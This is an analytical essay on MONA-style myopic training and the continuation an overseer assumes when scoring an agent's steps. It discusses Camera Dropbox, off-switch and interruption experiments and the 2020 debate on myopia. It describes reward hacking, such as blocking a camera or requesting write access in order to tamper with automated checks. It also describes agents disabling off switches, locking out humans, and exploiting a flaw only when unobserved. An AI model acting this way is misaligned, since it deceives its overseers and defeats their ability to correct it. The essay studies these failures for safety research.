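Letting the reference finish was best only when the reference was optimal, and even then the mixture was almost as good. The choice mattered less in a test on classifying computer network intrusions. When the learned policy made the earlier decisions, all three methods reached an average cost of 0.266 or 0.267, even with a bad reference.

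Chang and colleagues trace the weakness of reference rollouts to the same gap that limits Theorem C.4. In their counterexample, if the reference finishes, the two opening moves lead to losses of 1 and slightly more than 1, so the learner picks the first. But the learner has a better second move than the reference, and with that move the other opening would have led to a much lower loss. Missing such a combination only hurts a parser, but in MONA the combination could also be a multi-step hack. A mixture that includes the agent's own continuation would give partial credit to both good combinations and hacks.

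### When nobody makes the check

The assumption can also make a dangerous step look safe. Suppose the agent has to convert old records to a new format. It can convert the live records directly, which is quick but has a 10% chance of damaging some of them. Or it can convert and verify a copy first, which always works but loses 0.03 of the reward to the extra time. The system keeps a backup for one day. A careful human would inspect the records before the backup expired, and would catch and repair any damage 95% of the time. The agent does not inspect them. These numbers are invented, like those for the pipeline.

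| Step | A human continues | The agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the live records | **0.995** | 0.90 |
| Convert and verify a copy | 0.97 | **0.97** |

An overseer who assumes that a human will take over approves the direct conversion, expecting it to fail once in 200 attempts, but it actually fails once in 10. Assuming a more careful human would only raise the score of the risky step.

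This result is consistent with Theorem C.4, which implies that the agent should do at least as well as a human who converted the live records and achieved 0.995. The theorem holds only if the agent takes the highest-scoring action at every later step, and at some point that action is to inspect the records. The overseer's scores give the agent little reason to do it soon. If the agent moves on to other work, the imagined human takes over one step later and inspects the records then, so moving on gets the same score as inspecting. The same is true at the next step. The score for moving on falls to 0.90 only when the backup is about to expire.

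If the overseer's forecasts were exact, the agent would inspect the records at the last possible moment. But if the overseer misjudges when the backup expires, or the agent has never learned to inspect records properly, nobody inspects them.

Ross and Bagnell describe a similar failure in a driving example. An expert driver takes a short, narrow road with cliffs on either side. The learner could never stay on that road, but it could manage a longer, safer route. Because the expert's cost-to-go is low on the narrow road, AggreVaTe steers the learner there, and it eventually falls off. The ε_class term in their guarantee is large in this case. The expert's cost-to-go is an accurate forecast if the expert keeps driving, but it is far too optimistic when the learner drives.

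### Making the forecast match what happens

The most direct fix is to have a human actually take over. If a person inspects the records after each live conversion, the forecast of 0.995 is correct. The overseer needs to arrange this only after steps whose score depends on something the human would do and the agent might not. That still takes people's time, and the overseer has to recognize those steps. Another option is to require the agent to include the check in the same step, so that the step's safety no longer depends on who acts next.

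*VH-GPO* (2026) uses real handovers in the other direction, from a teacher back to an agent. After the teacher takes over partway through a task, the training algorithm searches for the earliest point at which a frozen copy of the agent can finish without help, and confirms that point with fresh attempts before using it. Such a test would have shown that the learner could not drive the narrow road. But the test relies on observed outcomes, which MONA tries to keep out of approval.

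Ross and Bagnell suggest a different remedy when the learner cannot match the expert. They start the learner in situations the expert tends to reach and score actions by the learner's own future costs. This corrects the optimism, but it again assumes that the current agent continues, which brings back the incentives that assumption creates.

An overseer can also score each step under both continuations and average the results. With equal weights, live conversion scores about 0.95, below the verified copy's 0.97. In the pipeline example, the plain script scores 0.725 and the scaffold 0.525. The scaffold would score higher than the script only if the human continuation had a weight below one-sixth. But averaging only partly removes the unwanted incentive. With equal weights, if the agent gets better at exploiting its scaffold and raises its own chance of success by 0.10, the scaffold's score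 rises by 0.05.

Using the lower of the two forecasts removes that incentive as long as the human's forecast is the lower one. The scaffold stays at 0.20 however skilled the agent becomes, and live conversion drops to 0.90. This rule seems better where safety matters most. But it also rejects the repair queue in step D, which only the agent could finish.

### Chess programs with weaker partners

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used chess to test directly whether a strong player can learn to leave positions that a weak one can handle. They put a strong and a weak program on each team and tossed a coin before every move to decide which one would play it. The partners could not consult each other. The weak player was Maia, a program that imitates human players at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. The opposing team's strong player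 was Leela, which plays at a superhuman level.

Three strong programs were built to partner with Maia. Tree searches ahead using only Maia's predictions, as if Maia would make all the later moves. Expector looks two moves ahead, one for each side, and averages over who might play them. Attuned is a version of Leela trained further on 10,000 games in the team format. The table shows each program's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win.

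| Program | With Maia, against Leela and Maia | Alone, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | **66.5%** | **14.0%** |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |

All three beat Leela as team players despite losing badly to it in ordinary chess. Being weaker did not help by itself, since a team with Maia in both roles scored only 7.5%. The expector's moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but they reduced its partner's losses by a much larger amount. Its own moves gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, while its partner gave up 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

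Some of this success came from setting traps for the other team's Maia. The expector scored 62.5% when Hamade and colleagues had it consider only how to trap this weak opponent, and 57.0% when it considered only how to help its partner. The lower figure is the fairer guide to what planning for a weaker successor can achieve, because an ordinary handover has no equivalent to trapping an opponent.

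The gains also depended on knowing the partner. An expector designed for the weak version of Maia scored 53.0% with a stronger version that imitates players rated 1900. With a weakened version of Stockfish, a more conventional chess program, it lost, scoring 44.0%, even though this partner was about as strong as the original Maia. Expectors built around the generic Maia closest in rating were also tested with models of 23 individual human players. They had a median score of 53.3% and clearly won with 18 of the 23. No people played in these experiments, but the results suggest that a forecast for a typical human could be wrong about the particular person who takes over, even if the overseer has judged that person's skill correctly.

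Studies of language-model agents find that how well a handover goes also depends on the successor, although the successors in these studies are models, not people. *Handoff Debt* (2026) covers 6,120 runs in which coding agents took over interrupted tasks. Full records, summaries and structured notes did not rank consistently, because different successors did better with different formats. *AgentBaton* (2026) reports that a log file works better when a stronger model takes over from a weaker one. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, which is closer to a human taking over from a very capable agent, the best format depended on which model had done the earlier work and how far it had got.

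Better notes may help a successor only to a limited extent. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models lost some of the benefit of memory when one agent passed its lessons to another. The two strongest models lost 19% and 26% of that benefit, and the rest lost 30–48%. Most of the loss came from compressing the notes repeatedly, and the notes were inadequate because their writers had not yet worked out the rules of the task. Approval based on a human takeover can encourage an agent to write down what it knows, but an overseer who imagines a fully informed successor will score the agent's work too highly.

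### Interruptions and overrides

In the pipeline example, a handover after step B reduces the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.20. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a human will step in at that point. An overseer who expects the agent to continue unless somebody intervenes would forecast 0.655. If the agent first took a step that prevented the intervention, the forecast would rise to 0.85, so accurate approval would reward the agent for keeping the human out.

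An overseer who assumes a human will take over forecasts 0.20 whether or not anyone intervenes, so a takeover doesn't lower the score and there is nothing to gain by preventing one. Locking the human out of the system would lower the score, because the imagined human would need access to finish the work.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how such incentives arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of its job, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its owners want the boxes from outside.

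"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave as if nobody will interrupt it again. An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives does not have this property. In one of the paper's examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2, by entering a state where people may interrupt it. It can also stay where nobody interrupts it and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8. Frequent interruptions bring the first total below 1.75, so the agent then does better by staying where nobody interrupts it.

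Whether an algorithm learns this kind of avoidance depends on the continuation it assumes. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, revise their estimate of an action's value toward different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q-value available in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q-value of the action that actually came next)

A human override can change the agent's next action and therefore Sarsa's target, but it doesn't affect Q-learning's target, which uses the highest available Q-value whatever action comes next. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as interruptions leave the agent enough opportunity to explore. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a simple modification makes it so.

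Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to other ways of changing an agent's actions. They distinguished two versions of Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that occurred, even if it was an override. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as if nobody would override it. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favors those that earn the most reward.

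In one test, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent disabled its off switch first. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random.

| Algorithm | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

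The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored every change to their future actions, whether it came from a supervisor or from damage they had done to themselves.

A third test gave the agents a chance to deceive their supervisor. They could work in a simulation or in reality, and in both, exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 point more than doing the task properly. If an agent chose reality, the supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulation and aborted the task if it would exploit the flaw there. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught every time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody would stop it. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents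 that got caught may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious.

MONA with an assumed human takeover gives the agent no reason to steer toward situations where people are less likely to step in later. But if a human can veto the current action, the immediate reward may depend on avoiding a veto, so the agent can still learn to make the action look acceptable. The whisky problem also remains. If the agent damages its own tools or memory, the overseer's forecast does not fall, because a human with separate tools could finish the task just as easily, even though it is the agent that has to carry on with the damage.

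## Assuming an idealized continuation

An overseer who assumes a human will take over rejects both the repair queue and the ambitious rewrite, because a person could never get through the queue and would usually fail at the rewrite. Both are good plans for a capable agent. The overseer can recognize their value by asking what each step would be worth if whoever continued from it made no mistakes. This forecast measures the opportunities a step opens up, and the overseer can make it without knowing the weaknesses of the agent or of a human successor.

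"No mistakes" doesn't fully describe an actor, though. A flawless cheat and a flawless employee would finish the same pipeline differently.

### Three ideal actors

An overseer who assumes an idealized continuation could mean the best policy for the measured reward. In the pipeline example, this policy does whatever is most likely to get the pipeline past its automated checks, and drops awkward records if that helps. The overseer could instead mean the best policy for the intended reward, which keeps the awkward records even if a badly written check then fails. Or the overseer could mean an improved version of the person who would really take over, with more time, knowledge or help but still able to make mistakes.

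Of these actors, the improved human is the easiest to study. The overseer can test what a person could do with an extra month by giving someone that time. Extra knowledge is harder to account for, because overseers can't easily say what they would do with facts they don't have. The effect of extra help depends on who provides it. If the agent in training is the helper, the improved human can use the scaffold in step B. The forecast then rises from 0.20 toward the agent's own 0.85 and includes credit for any hack the agent would carry out for the person. An overseer who wants to keep the protection of a human continuation has to exclude the agent as a helper.

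Improving the actor is different from improving the forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from tournaments or entire research projects, as long as nobody uses the actual outcome of the agent's action. If a research team spends a month working out what the current agent would do next, it improves the forecast but leaves the continuation policy unchanged. Christiano's proposal also has an ideal judge, Hugh, who rates an action after long thought, but it doesn't require an ideal actor to take the actions that follow.

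### Theorem C.3: ideal approval gives an optimal agent

Farquhar and colleagues use an ideal continuation to prove that MONA need not cost any performance. Take a task with reward r, and let π* be a policy that earns the highest possible expected total from every situation. Write V*(s) for that total, and Q*(s,a) for the expected total from taking action a and then following π*. Ideal approval is the expected value of the next situation under π*:

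r^A(s,a) = E[V*(s′)]

According to Theorem C.3, a MONA agent that maximizes its score with this approval has an optimal policy for r. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the proof goes like this:

1. The agent's score for an action is r(s,a) + E[V*(s′)], which is Q*(s,a). In every situation, the agent takes the action with the highest Q*.
2. The highest Q* in a situation equals V*(s). It cannot be lower, because π* earns V*(s) by taking one of the available actions. It cannot be higher, because taking the better action once and then following π* would earn more than the best policy does.
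3. An agent that takes one step and then hands over to π* therefore loses nothing. Postponing the handover one step at a time, as in the proof of Theorem C.4, leaves the agent doing the whole task with an expected total of V*(s).

Unlike with a human continuation, postponing an idealized continuation can't improve the result, so a single round of training on exact forecasts reaches the best policy. Farquhar and colleagues call the theorem an "existence proof" that MONA can find an optimal policy if the feedback is good enough.

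An overseer who forecasts measured reward under π* gives different updates from ordinary training, but they lead to a policy that ordinary training would also reach if it worked perfectly. This differs from the policy gradient identity, under which an overseer who perfectly forecasts the current agent's measured reward reproduces each update of ordinary training, on average.

### Which reward the ideal actor maximizes

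Theorem C.3 holds for any reward, including a flawed one. Suppose r is the measured reward and some multi-step hack earns more of it than any honest plan. Then π* hacks, and Q* gives the first step of the hack full credit for reward that comes much later. Any such hack can therefore return, and if there are several, the agent learns the one that earns the most reward.

Assuming an idealized continuation can be worse than assuming that the current agent continues. An overseer who accurately forecasts the current agent's behavior credits a setup only as far as that agent can already exploit it. Suppose that the pipeline agent has one chance to request write access to its automated checks. The current agent would not know how to use the access and would write a plain script, so the request is worth about 0.75. The best policy for measured success would rewrite the checks and pass every time.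 An overseer who assumes that policy scores the request at 1.00, higher than the rewrite at 0.98. The agent learns to ask for access before it has ever tampered with a check, and then learns how to tamper from later scores. Ordinary training might never have found this hack, because the agent would first have had to find it by chance.

A person asked to imagine a flawless continuation would probably either not think of this one or object to it. The risk is greater when the forecast comes from a program that has learned, by search or long training, which situations lead to high measured reward. Such a program can approximate Q* without anyone knowing why it rates a situation highly.

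If r is the intended reward, the same theorem guarantees that the agent does what its designers want. But the overseer then needs to know how well each outcome serves the designers, how the world responds to each action, and what the best plan is. An overseer who could score every outcome correctly could use those scores in ordinary training and would not need MONA's protection against reward hacking.

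In practice, the overseer doesn't have to assume a perfect actor, because by Theorem C.4 the agent will be at least as good as whichever policy the overseer forecasts correctly. Assuming a competent and honest actor would be safer than assuming an optimal one whose goals the overseer has slightly wrong.

### Camera Dropbox

Camera Dropbox is small enough that the ideal continuation for the intended reward can be computed exactly. In most of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the world is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera just beyond the right end of the bottom row points along that row toward the hole. Each run starts from a random layout where no box touches an edge and both boxes can reach the hole. The run ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, so the agent can score with both boxes only if it first blocks the camera's view.

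The experiments use two rewards. The agent trains on the observed reward, which here is the measured reward. It never observes the ideal reward, which captures what the designers intend. The table leaves out the penalty of 0.01 per step.

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in one box while the camera watches | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | 2 | 0 |

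The researchers computed the best policy for the ideal reward using value iteration, a method that works out the value of every situation backward from the end of the task. They then used that policy's values as approval and added them to the observed reward for the current step.

The agent's score therefore combined a flawed immediate reward with a forecast for an honest ideal actor. Theorem C.3 assumes the same reward in both places, but combining them works here because the two rewards differ only when a second box goes in. Until the first box is in, the agent's score for every action equals that action's Q* for the ideal reward. Under that score, the agent gains nothing by blocking the camera, because the honest actor would push in only one box anyway and the run would continue with a penalty of 0.01 per step.

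The flaw in the immediate reward is still there. If the camera were blocked, one box were already in the hole, and the second box were one push away, the agent would push the second box in, because the observed reward for that step is 1 and the approval contains no penalty for it. The agent avoids this single-step hack only because nothing in its training leads it into that situation.

### Longer horizons and noisier forecasts

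Farquhar and colleagues also varied the optimization horizon, M, which is the number of steps whose rewards the agent optimizes together. MONA uses M = 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning sets M to the length of the task, here 50. With exact approval, the agent with M = 1 did not learn the hack. Blocking the camera became more common as M grew, because the agent's own optimization then covered the steps from blocking the camera to getting the second point.

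The safe range of M depends on the length of the hack. In a modified version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of a real system would not know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess low.

A longer horizon doesn't always raise the reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent does well because the choice that looks best immediately also happens to be best in the long run. Looking ahead only two of the three steps leads the second agent away from that choice.

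To imitate a less reliable overseer, the researchers added random noise to the approval values. With more noise, the myopic agent performed the intended behavior less consistently. A move toward the hole raises the ideal actor's value by only 0.01, so a small error can make a useful move look worse than a wasted one. A longer horizon helped the agent recover. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon length gave good performance without any hacking.

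With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. In this experiment, a bad enough forecast was therefore worse for safety than no forecast. The noise was random and did not favor hacks. A human or a learned model that misunderstands the camera would make related mistakes in many situations, which this experiment does not test.

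### Replacing the exact forecast with a learned one

When Heath tried a learned overseer in the same grid world, the best run had no hacking but only 11.9% intended behavior, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval.

That run used M = 1 and an overseer trained on 512 examples. The overseer's two models, which predict intended behavior and hacking, were simple classifiers that took the time, situation and action as inputs. Heath also tried larger sets of examples, a horizon of four steps, and several ways of adjusting the classifiers' probabilities. None of the learned overseers brought back strong hacking, but the agent usually failed at the task.

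An agent that can hardly push one box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat by pushing in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath raises this problem and suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Most of the results also come from a single run per setting.

The fall from 99.9% to 11.9% reflects several changes. Training lasted 1,536 steps instead of about a million, and learned scores replaced exact ones. The continuation policy probably changed too. A classifier trained on sampled runs learns how often an action led to intended behavior under the policy that produced those runs, and that policy may not resemble an ideal actor. Isolating the effect of the learned overseer would require comparing it with exact approval after the same 1,536 steps, and with a learned model of the ideal policy's values.

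### The 2020 debate about myopic training

Five years before MONA, AI safety researchers were arguing about whether far-sighted approval differs from ordinary reward in any way that matters. Richard Ngo, whose criticism Farquhar and colleagues cite, thought myopic training had unclear benefits and large drawbacks. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, defended it, and Abram Demski asked what that defense depended on.

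Ngo first argued that myopic training is harder for the overseer, who must know in advance why each action is good. In ordinary training, the overseer only has to recognize a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions led to it. Ngo then argued that the best feedback for myopic training is Q*. To choose the action with the highest Q*, an agent benefits from planning how to reach high reward, just as an ordinary agent does. Myopic training therefore does not ensure that the agent will think only about its next step. Shah agreed with this last point, and Theorem C.3 confirms that the two kinds of training can lead to the same policy.

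The equivalence also runs the other way. Let M(s,a) now stand for any approval signal. Ngo showed that it has a matching reward:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ · max M(s′,a′)

The optimal Q-values for a reward R satisfy Q*(s,a) = E[R + γ · max Q*(s′,a′)], where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation s′ and is zero at the end of the task. If we substitute M for Q*, the maximum term in R cancels the one in the equation, leaving M(s,a) on both sides. M is therefore the optimal Q-function for R, so an ordinary agent that maximizes R acts like a myopic agent that maximizes M.

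The algebra is right, but R is an unusual reward. Adding it up over a whole run, with t counting the steps from 0, gives

total = M(s₀,a₀) − Σ γᵗ · [max M(sₜ,a) − M(sₜ,aₜ)]

where the sum starts at the second action. From then on, the agent can only lose, by the amount that each action falls short of the highest-scoring alternative. It gains nothing by reaching a situation where the overseer scores generously, because R has already subtracted the best score available there. An agent in ordinary training on the plain sum of its approvals would gain from reaching such a situation, and could learn to win the overseer over early in order to collect inflated scores later.

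Ngo's formula also turns randomly chosen scores into a matching reward, so the existence of R cannot show that an approval signal is dangerous. It does show that calling a training method myopic tells us very little about its danger, which depends on how the overseer arrives at M.

Ngo argued that an overseer who predicts what an agent will do next can be manipulated by the prediction. In Ngo's example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. The predicted propaganda sways the overseer, who then gives the first paragraph a higher score. Vaguer predictions would avoid this, but Ngo thought they wouldn't be detailed enough for supervising difficult work. An overseer of rocket construction, for example, would have to know months ahead why the agent needs a particular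 bolt.

Ngo's objection seems too pessimistic about vague predictions. An overseer can see that a bolt matches a sound design without predicting everything the agent will do with it. In the test-driven development experiment, the scores for the tests ignored the code that came afterward, and the agents still became better programmers. But those were short Python problems, and the objection is stronger when a step is useful only because of details far in the future.

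Shah's main defense was that small errors in approval are unlikely to encourage catastrophic behavior, while small errors in a reward can. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points by going in circles. Shah argued that a person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves whatever seems likely to produce more berries, the agent learns to acquire power and resources, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries. Shah replied that the overseer would see the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove. But Ngo pointed out that an overseer who can notice such an attempt can also penalize it in an ordinary reward.

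A worst-case calculation favors neither of them. If every approval score is wrong by up to ε, the agent may lose as much as 2εT over T steps, and so may an ordinary agent whose rewards are all wrong by up to ε. Shah's claim is more convincing when only a few scores are wrong. In Camera Dropbox, the observed reward is wrong only about additional boxes. Ordinary training passes that error back to every earlier action that leads toward a second box, and the agent changes its whole run because of it. In the MONA experiment, the same error affects the agent only if it is already about to push a second box in.

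Demski saw that this advantage doesn't come from setting γ to 0, since training an agent myopically to imitate a Q-learning agent is not significantly different from Q-learning. Demski thought a useful definition of myopia would identify training in which small errors in the scores rarely cause large errors in the outcome. Independent mistakes in an overseer's answers would be tolerable, unlike a mistaken conclusion about human values that influenced many other answers. Demski did not know how to turn this into a definition.

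The continuation policy supplies part of the answer. Suppose the reward for one action, b, in one situation, x, is too high by δ. For any earlier action a in situation s, and again without discounting, the resulting error in the forecast is

error in Q^μ(s,a) = δ · (expected number of times μ later takes b in x)

If μ is a person who would never go near x, the error is zero. If μ is the best policy for the flawed reward and δ is large enough to make x worth pursuing, μ heads for x whenever it can, and the error enters the score of every action that leads there. For this kind of mistake, Shah's claim therefore holds for an overseer who assumes an honest continuation but fails for one who assumes the best policy for measured reward. Neither assumption helps an overseer who generally misunderstands what people want, because that misunderstanding would distort the scores under any continuation.

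Shah came to see the central disagreement as whether people can approve actions in any way other than by estimating their consequences. Shah thought they could, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they trained, perhaps with AI assistance. When the agent is the more capable one, Shah conceded, the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences. The approval that MONA's designers recommend is an estimate of how useful an action will be, so Ngo's criticism applies to it more directly than it would to approval by rules of thumb. (Ngo and Shah also discussed letting the overseer watch a whole run before scoring its steps, which MONA rules out.)

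### The competence gap

Even a perfect forecast of how well an honest ideal actor would do can mislead an agent that can't do as well. The gap between the ideal actor's performance and the agent's is widest for the ambitious rewrite in the pipeline example.

| Step | Ideal actor continues | Current agent continues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain script | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| B: compact scaffold | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
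| C: ambitious rewrite | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

If every step had the same gap, the ideal forecast would be too high but would still rank the steps correctly. Here, an overseer who prefers C to A gains 0.08 in potential success but loses 0.35 in actual success. The ideal scores are also close together, which makes them easy to misrank, for reasons given in the next section.

Theorem C.3 doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee of an optimal agent assumes that the agent takes the highest-scoring action at every step, including all the steps needed to finish the rewrite. Suppose the rewrite requires 20 further decisions and a single wrong one ruins it. An agent that makes each decision correctly 95.6% of the time succeeds about 40% of the time. To match the 0.75 it achieves with a plain script, it would have to make each decision correctly about 98.6% of the time. An agent that is still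 learning, or is too small a model to learn the task fully, can follow the overseer's scores quite closely and still do badly.

Ordinary training would correct the choice of C, because the agent would attempt the rewrite, usually fail, and become less likely to try again. A MONA agent's failures don't correct it in this way. Each failed rewrite leaves the first step's score at 0.98, because an ideal actor would have succeeded. The agent improves only if it learns the later steps, and until then it keeps starting projects it usually can't finish. Ross and Bagnell's learner had the same problem when it followed an expert onto a narrow road between cliffs, even though that expert was only a skilled driver and not an ideal one.

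Some of these failures are easy to spot. A half-built rewrite that fails its checks will attract attention, which a successful hack may not, and the overseer can then change the assumption. Other failures cause damage before the overseer can correct the assumption. In the record-conversion example, an ideal actor would always inspect the live records before the backup expired and repair whatever was broken. Assuming such an actor gives the risky direct conversion a score close to 1.00, even though the real agent damages the records in one case out of ten.

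Moral philosophers argue about the same question in a person's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard example, Professor Procrastinate, to Holly Smith, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. In the encyclopedia's version, a student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees to review the paper and does, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, somebody else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. But if she agrees, she will never write the review, and the student will get no offer. Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her, while actualists hold that she should decline. Jackson and Pargetter take the actualist side. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism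 Dispute* (2009), they judge an option by what a person would do if they adopted it. An overseer who scores C at 0.98 reasons like a possibilist, and one who scores it at 0.40 reasons like an actualist. But the overseer's position is closer to that of a friend Procrastinate asks for advice. Some possibilists accept that the friend should tell her to decline, because that is the best the friend can do given how she will behave. By the same reasoning, even an overseer who believes that the agent ought to finish the rewrite has good reason not to recommend starting it.

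## How capable the assumed continuation should be

In the pipeline example, an ideal actor's chances of success after steps A and B differ by only 0.02, so an error of 0.03 in either forecast could make the worse step look better. The more capable the assumed actor, the less the current step matters, and an actor that could recover from anything would make every step look equally good. An actor that would fail after any step causes the same problem.

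Training responds only to differences between scores, so the agent learns as little from a forecast of 0.99 for every step as from one of 0.01. An overseer therefore has to decide how capable the continuation should be, as well as whose it is. Most of the evidence comes from language models that solve math problems step by step, because researchers can easily swap the model that finishes a solution and check the answer automatically.

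### Best-of-K continuations

One way to strengthen a continuation without changing the model is to let it try K times and keep a correct result if there is one. This is called best-of-K. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q after some step, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − Q)^K, provided they are independent. The step's value under best-of-K is therefore

1 − (1 − Q)^K

The table applies this to two steps, one with a Q of 0.1 and the other with a Q of 0.3.

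| K | Weaker step | Better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | **0.42** |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The gap more than doubles between K = 1 and K = 4, peaks at K = 5, and is close to zero by K = 32. The best K depends on how hard the task is for the agent. For steps with Q-values of 0.01 and 0.03, the gap is widest at about K = 54. For steps with Q-values of 0.7 and 0.9, a second attempt (K = 2) narrows the gap from 0.20 to 0.08. A struggling agent therefore learns more from a continuation stronger than itself, while a capable agent may need one weaker than itself.

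The Best-of-K formula never changes which step ranks higher, because its result always rises with Q. It only enlarges or shrinks the differences between steps that already exist under the agent's own continuation.

### Provers that complement the agent

Setlur and colleagues, who add step scores to the ordinary outcome reward, call the policy that finishes the solution a prover. A prover identical to the agent adds nothing new. They conclude that for another policy to help, its advantages must differ clearly among the steps the agent tends to take, and it must not disagree too much with the agent about which steps are better.

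Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much one small training update improves the agent. The bound is proportional to

Var[A^μ(s,a)] + E[A^π(s,a) · A^μ(s,a)]

Here π is the agent, μ is the prover, and both terms are computed over actions the agent chooses. The first term measures contrast. The second becomes negative if the prover favors steps that lower the agent's chances of success.

The bound cannot hold in general, because it promises too much from contrast alone. If an agent almost never succeeds, whatever step it takes, one small update barely improves its results, however sharply the prover separates its steps. (The published proof reverses a sign on the way to the variance term.) For the same kind of update, with equal weight on the two rewards, a direct calculation gives an improvement proportional to

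E[A^π(s,a)²] + E[A^π(s,a) · A^μ(s,a)]

The first term is the improvement that outcome rewards would produce alone. The prover affects only the second term, so differences in its chances of success help immediately only where they match differences in the agent's own chances.

If the agent chooses the two steps in the table equally often, its own advantages are +0.1 and −0.1, so the first term is 0.010. A best-of-4 prover adds 0.021, which roughly triples the improvement, while a best-of-32 prover adds less than 0.002. The practical advice of Setlur and colleagues therefore holds in this case, although the theorem behind it needs correcting.

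They also tested the idea on a toy task in which an agent had to produce a sequence containing five hidden symbols in the right order. They could set the prover's strength with a single number. The agent started at a strength of 5. With a prover at 10, it reached perfect accuracy within 350 training iterations, about ten times as efficiently as with outcome rewards alone. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Outside that range, the prover's advantages were close to zero in most situations.

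### Experiments with Gemma models

In the larger experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B) on competition math problems. They then trained a separate model to predict the prover's advantages and used its predictions in two ways.

In the first experiment, the predictions guided a search as the agent answered a question. At each round, the agent proposed several next steps and the search kept the partial solutions with the highest combined scores. With the 2B agent, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 at every search size. In the second experiment, the predictions served as step rewards in reinforcement learning. The table shows which model made the best prover for each agent.

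| Agent | Best prover in search | Best prover in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 9B | 2B |
| 9B | 27B | 2B |
| 27B | 9B | not tested |

The 27B agent did better in search with the weaker 9B prover than with itself as prover. In reinforcement learning, even the 9B agent did better with the 2B prover than with a 9B prover, the only alternative tested. Both provers fell behind the agents they were helping within a few updates but still improved the results. The best prover for the 2B agent was an earlier version of that agent, which could add something new because training had since changed the agent.

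The search was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking one with a model that scores only whole answers. It matched that method's accuracy with between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation. In reinforcement learning, step rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and reached a given accuracy with a sixth to a fifth of the training data.

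Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains to better exploration. Outcome rewards discourage every step of a failed solution, including the good ones, whereas a prover can still credit a step that made progress. The trained agent, with some search added, solved problems that the original model had missed in 256 attempts.

For both smaller agents, the best prover differs between the table's two columns, so these results don't give a general rule for how strong a prover should be. They do show that choosing the most capable model available can be a mistake.

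### Why a strong prover can reward rephrasing the question

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's Q-values instead of its advantages, the agents learned to rephrase the question and failed to solve it. Suppose the prover solves a problem 95% of the time, whether or not the agent rephrases it first. Rephrasing then has an advantage of 0 but a Q-value of 0.95.

In theory, advantages and Q-values give the same average update within a single situation, because they differ by the same amount for every action. But real training tries only a few actions at a time. If all scores are positive, each action the agent tries becomes more likely, and an agent that often restates the question can settle on this habit before it finds anything better.

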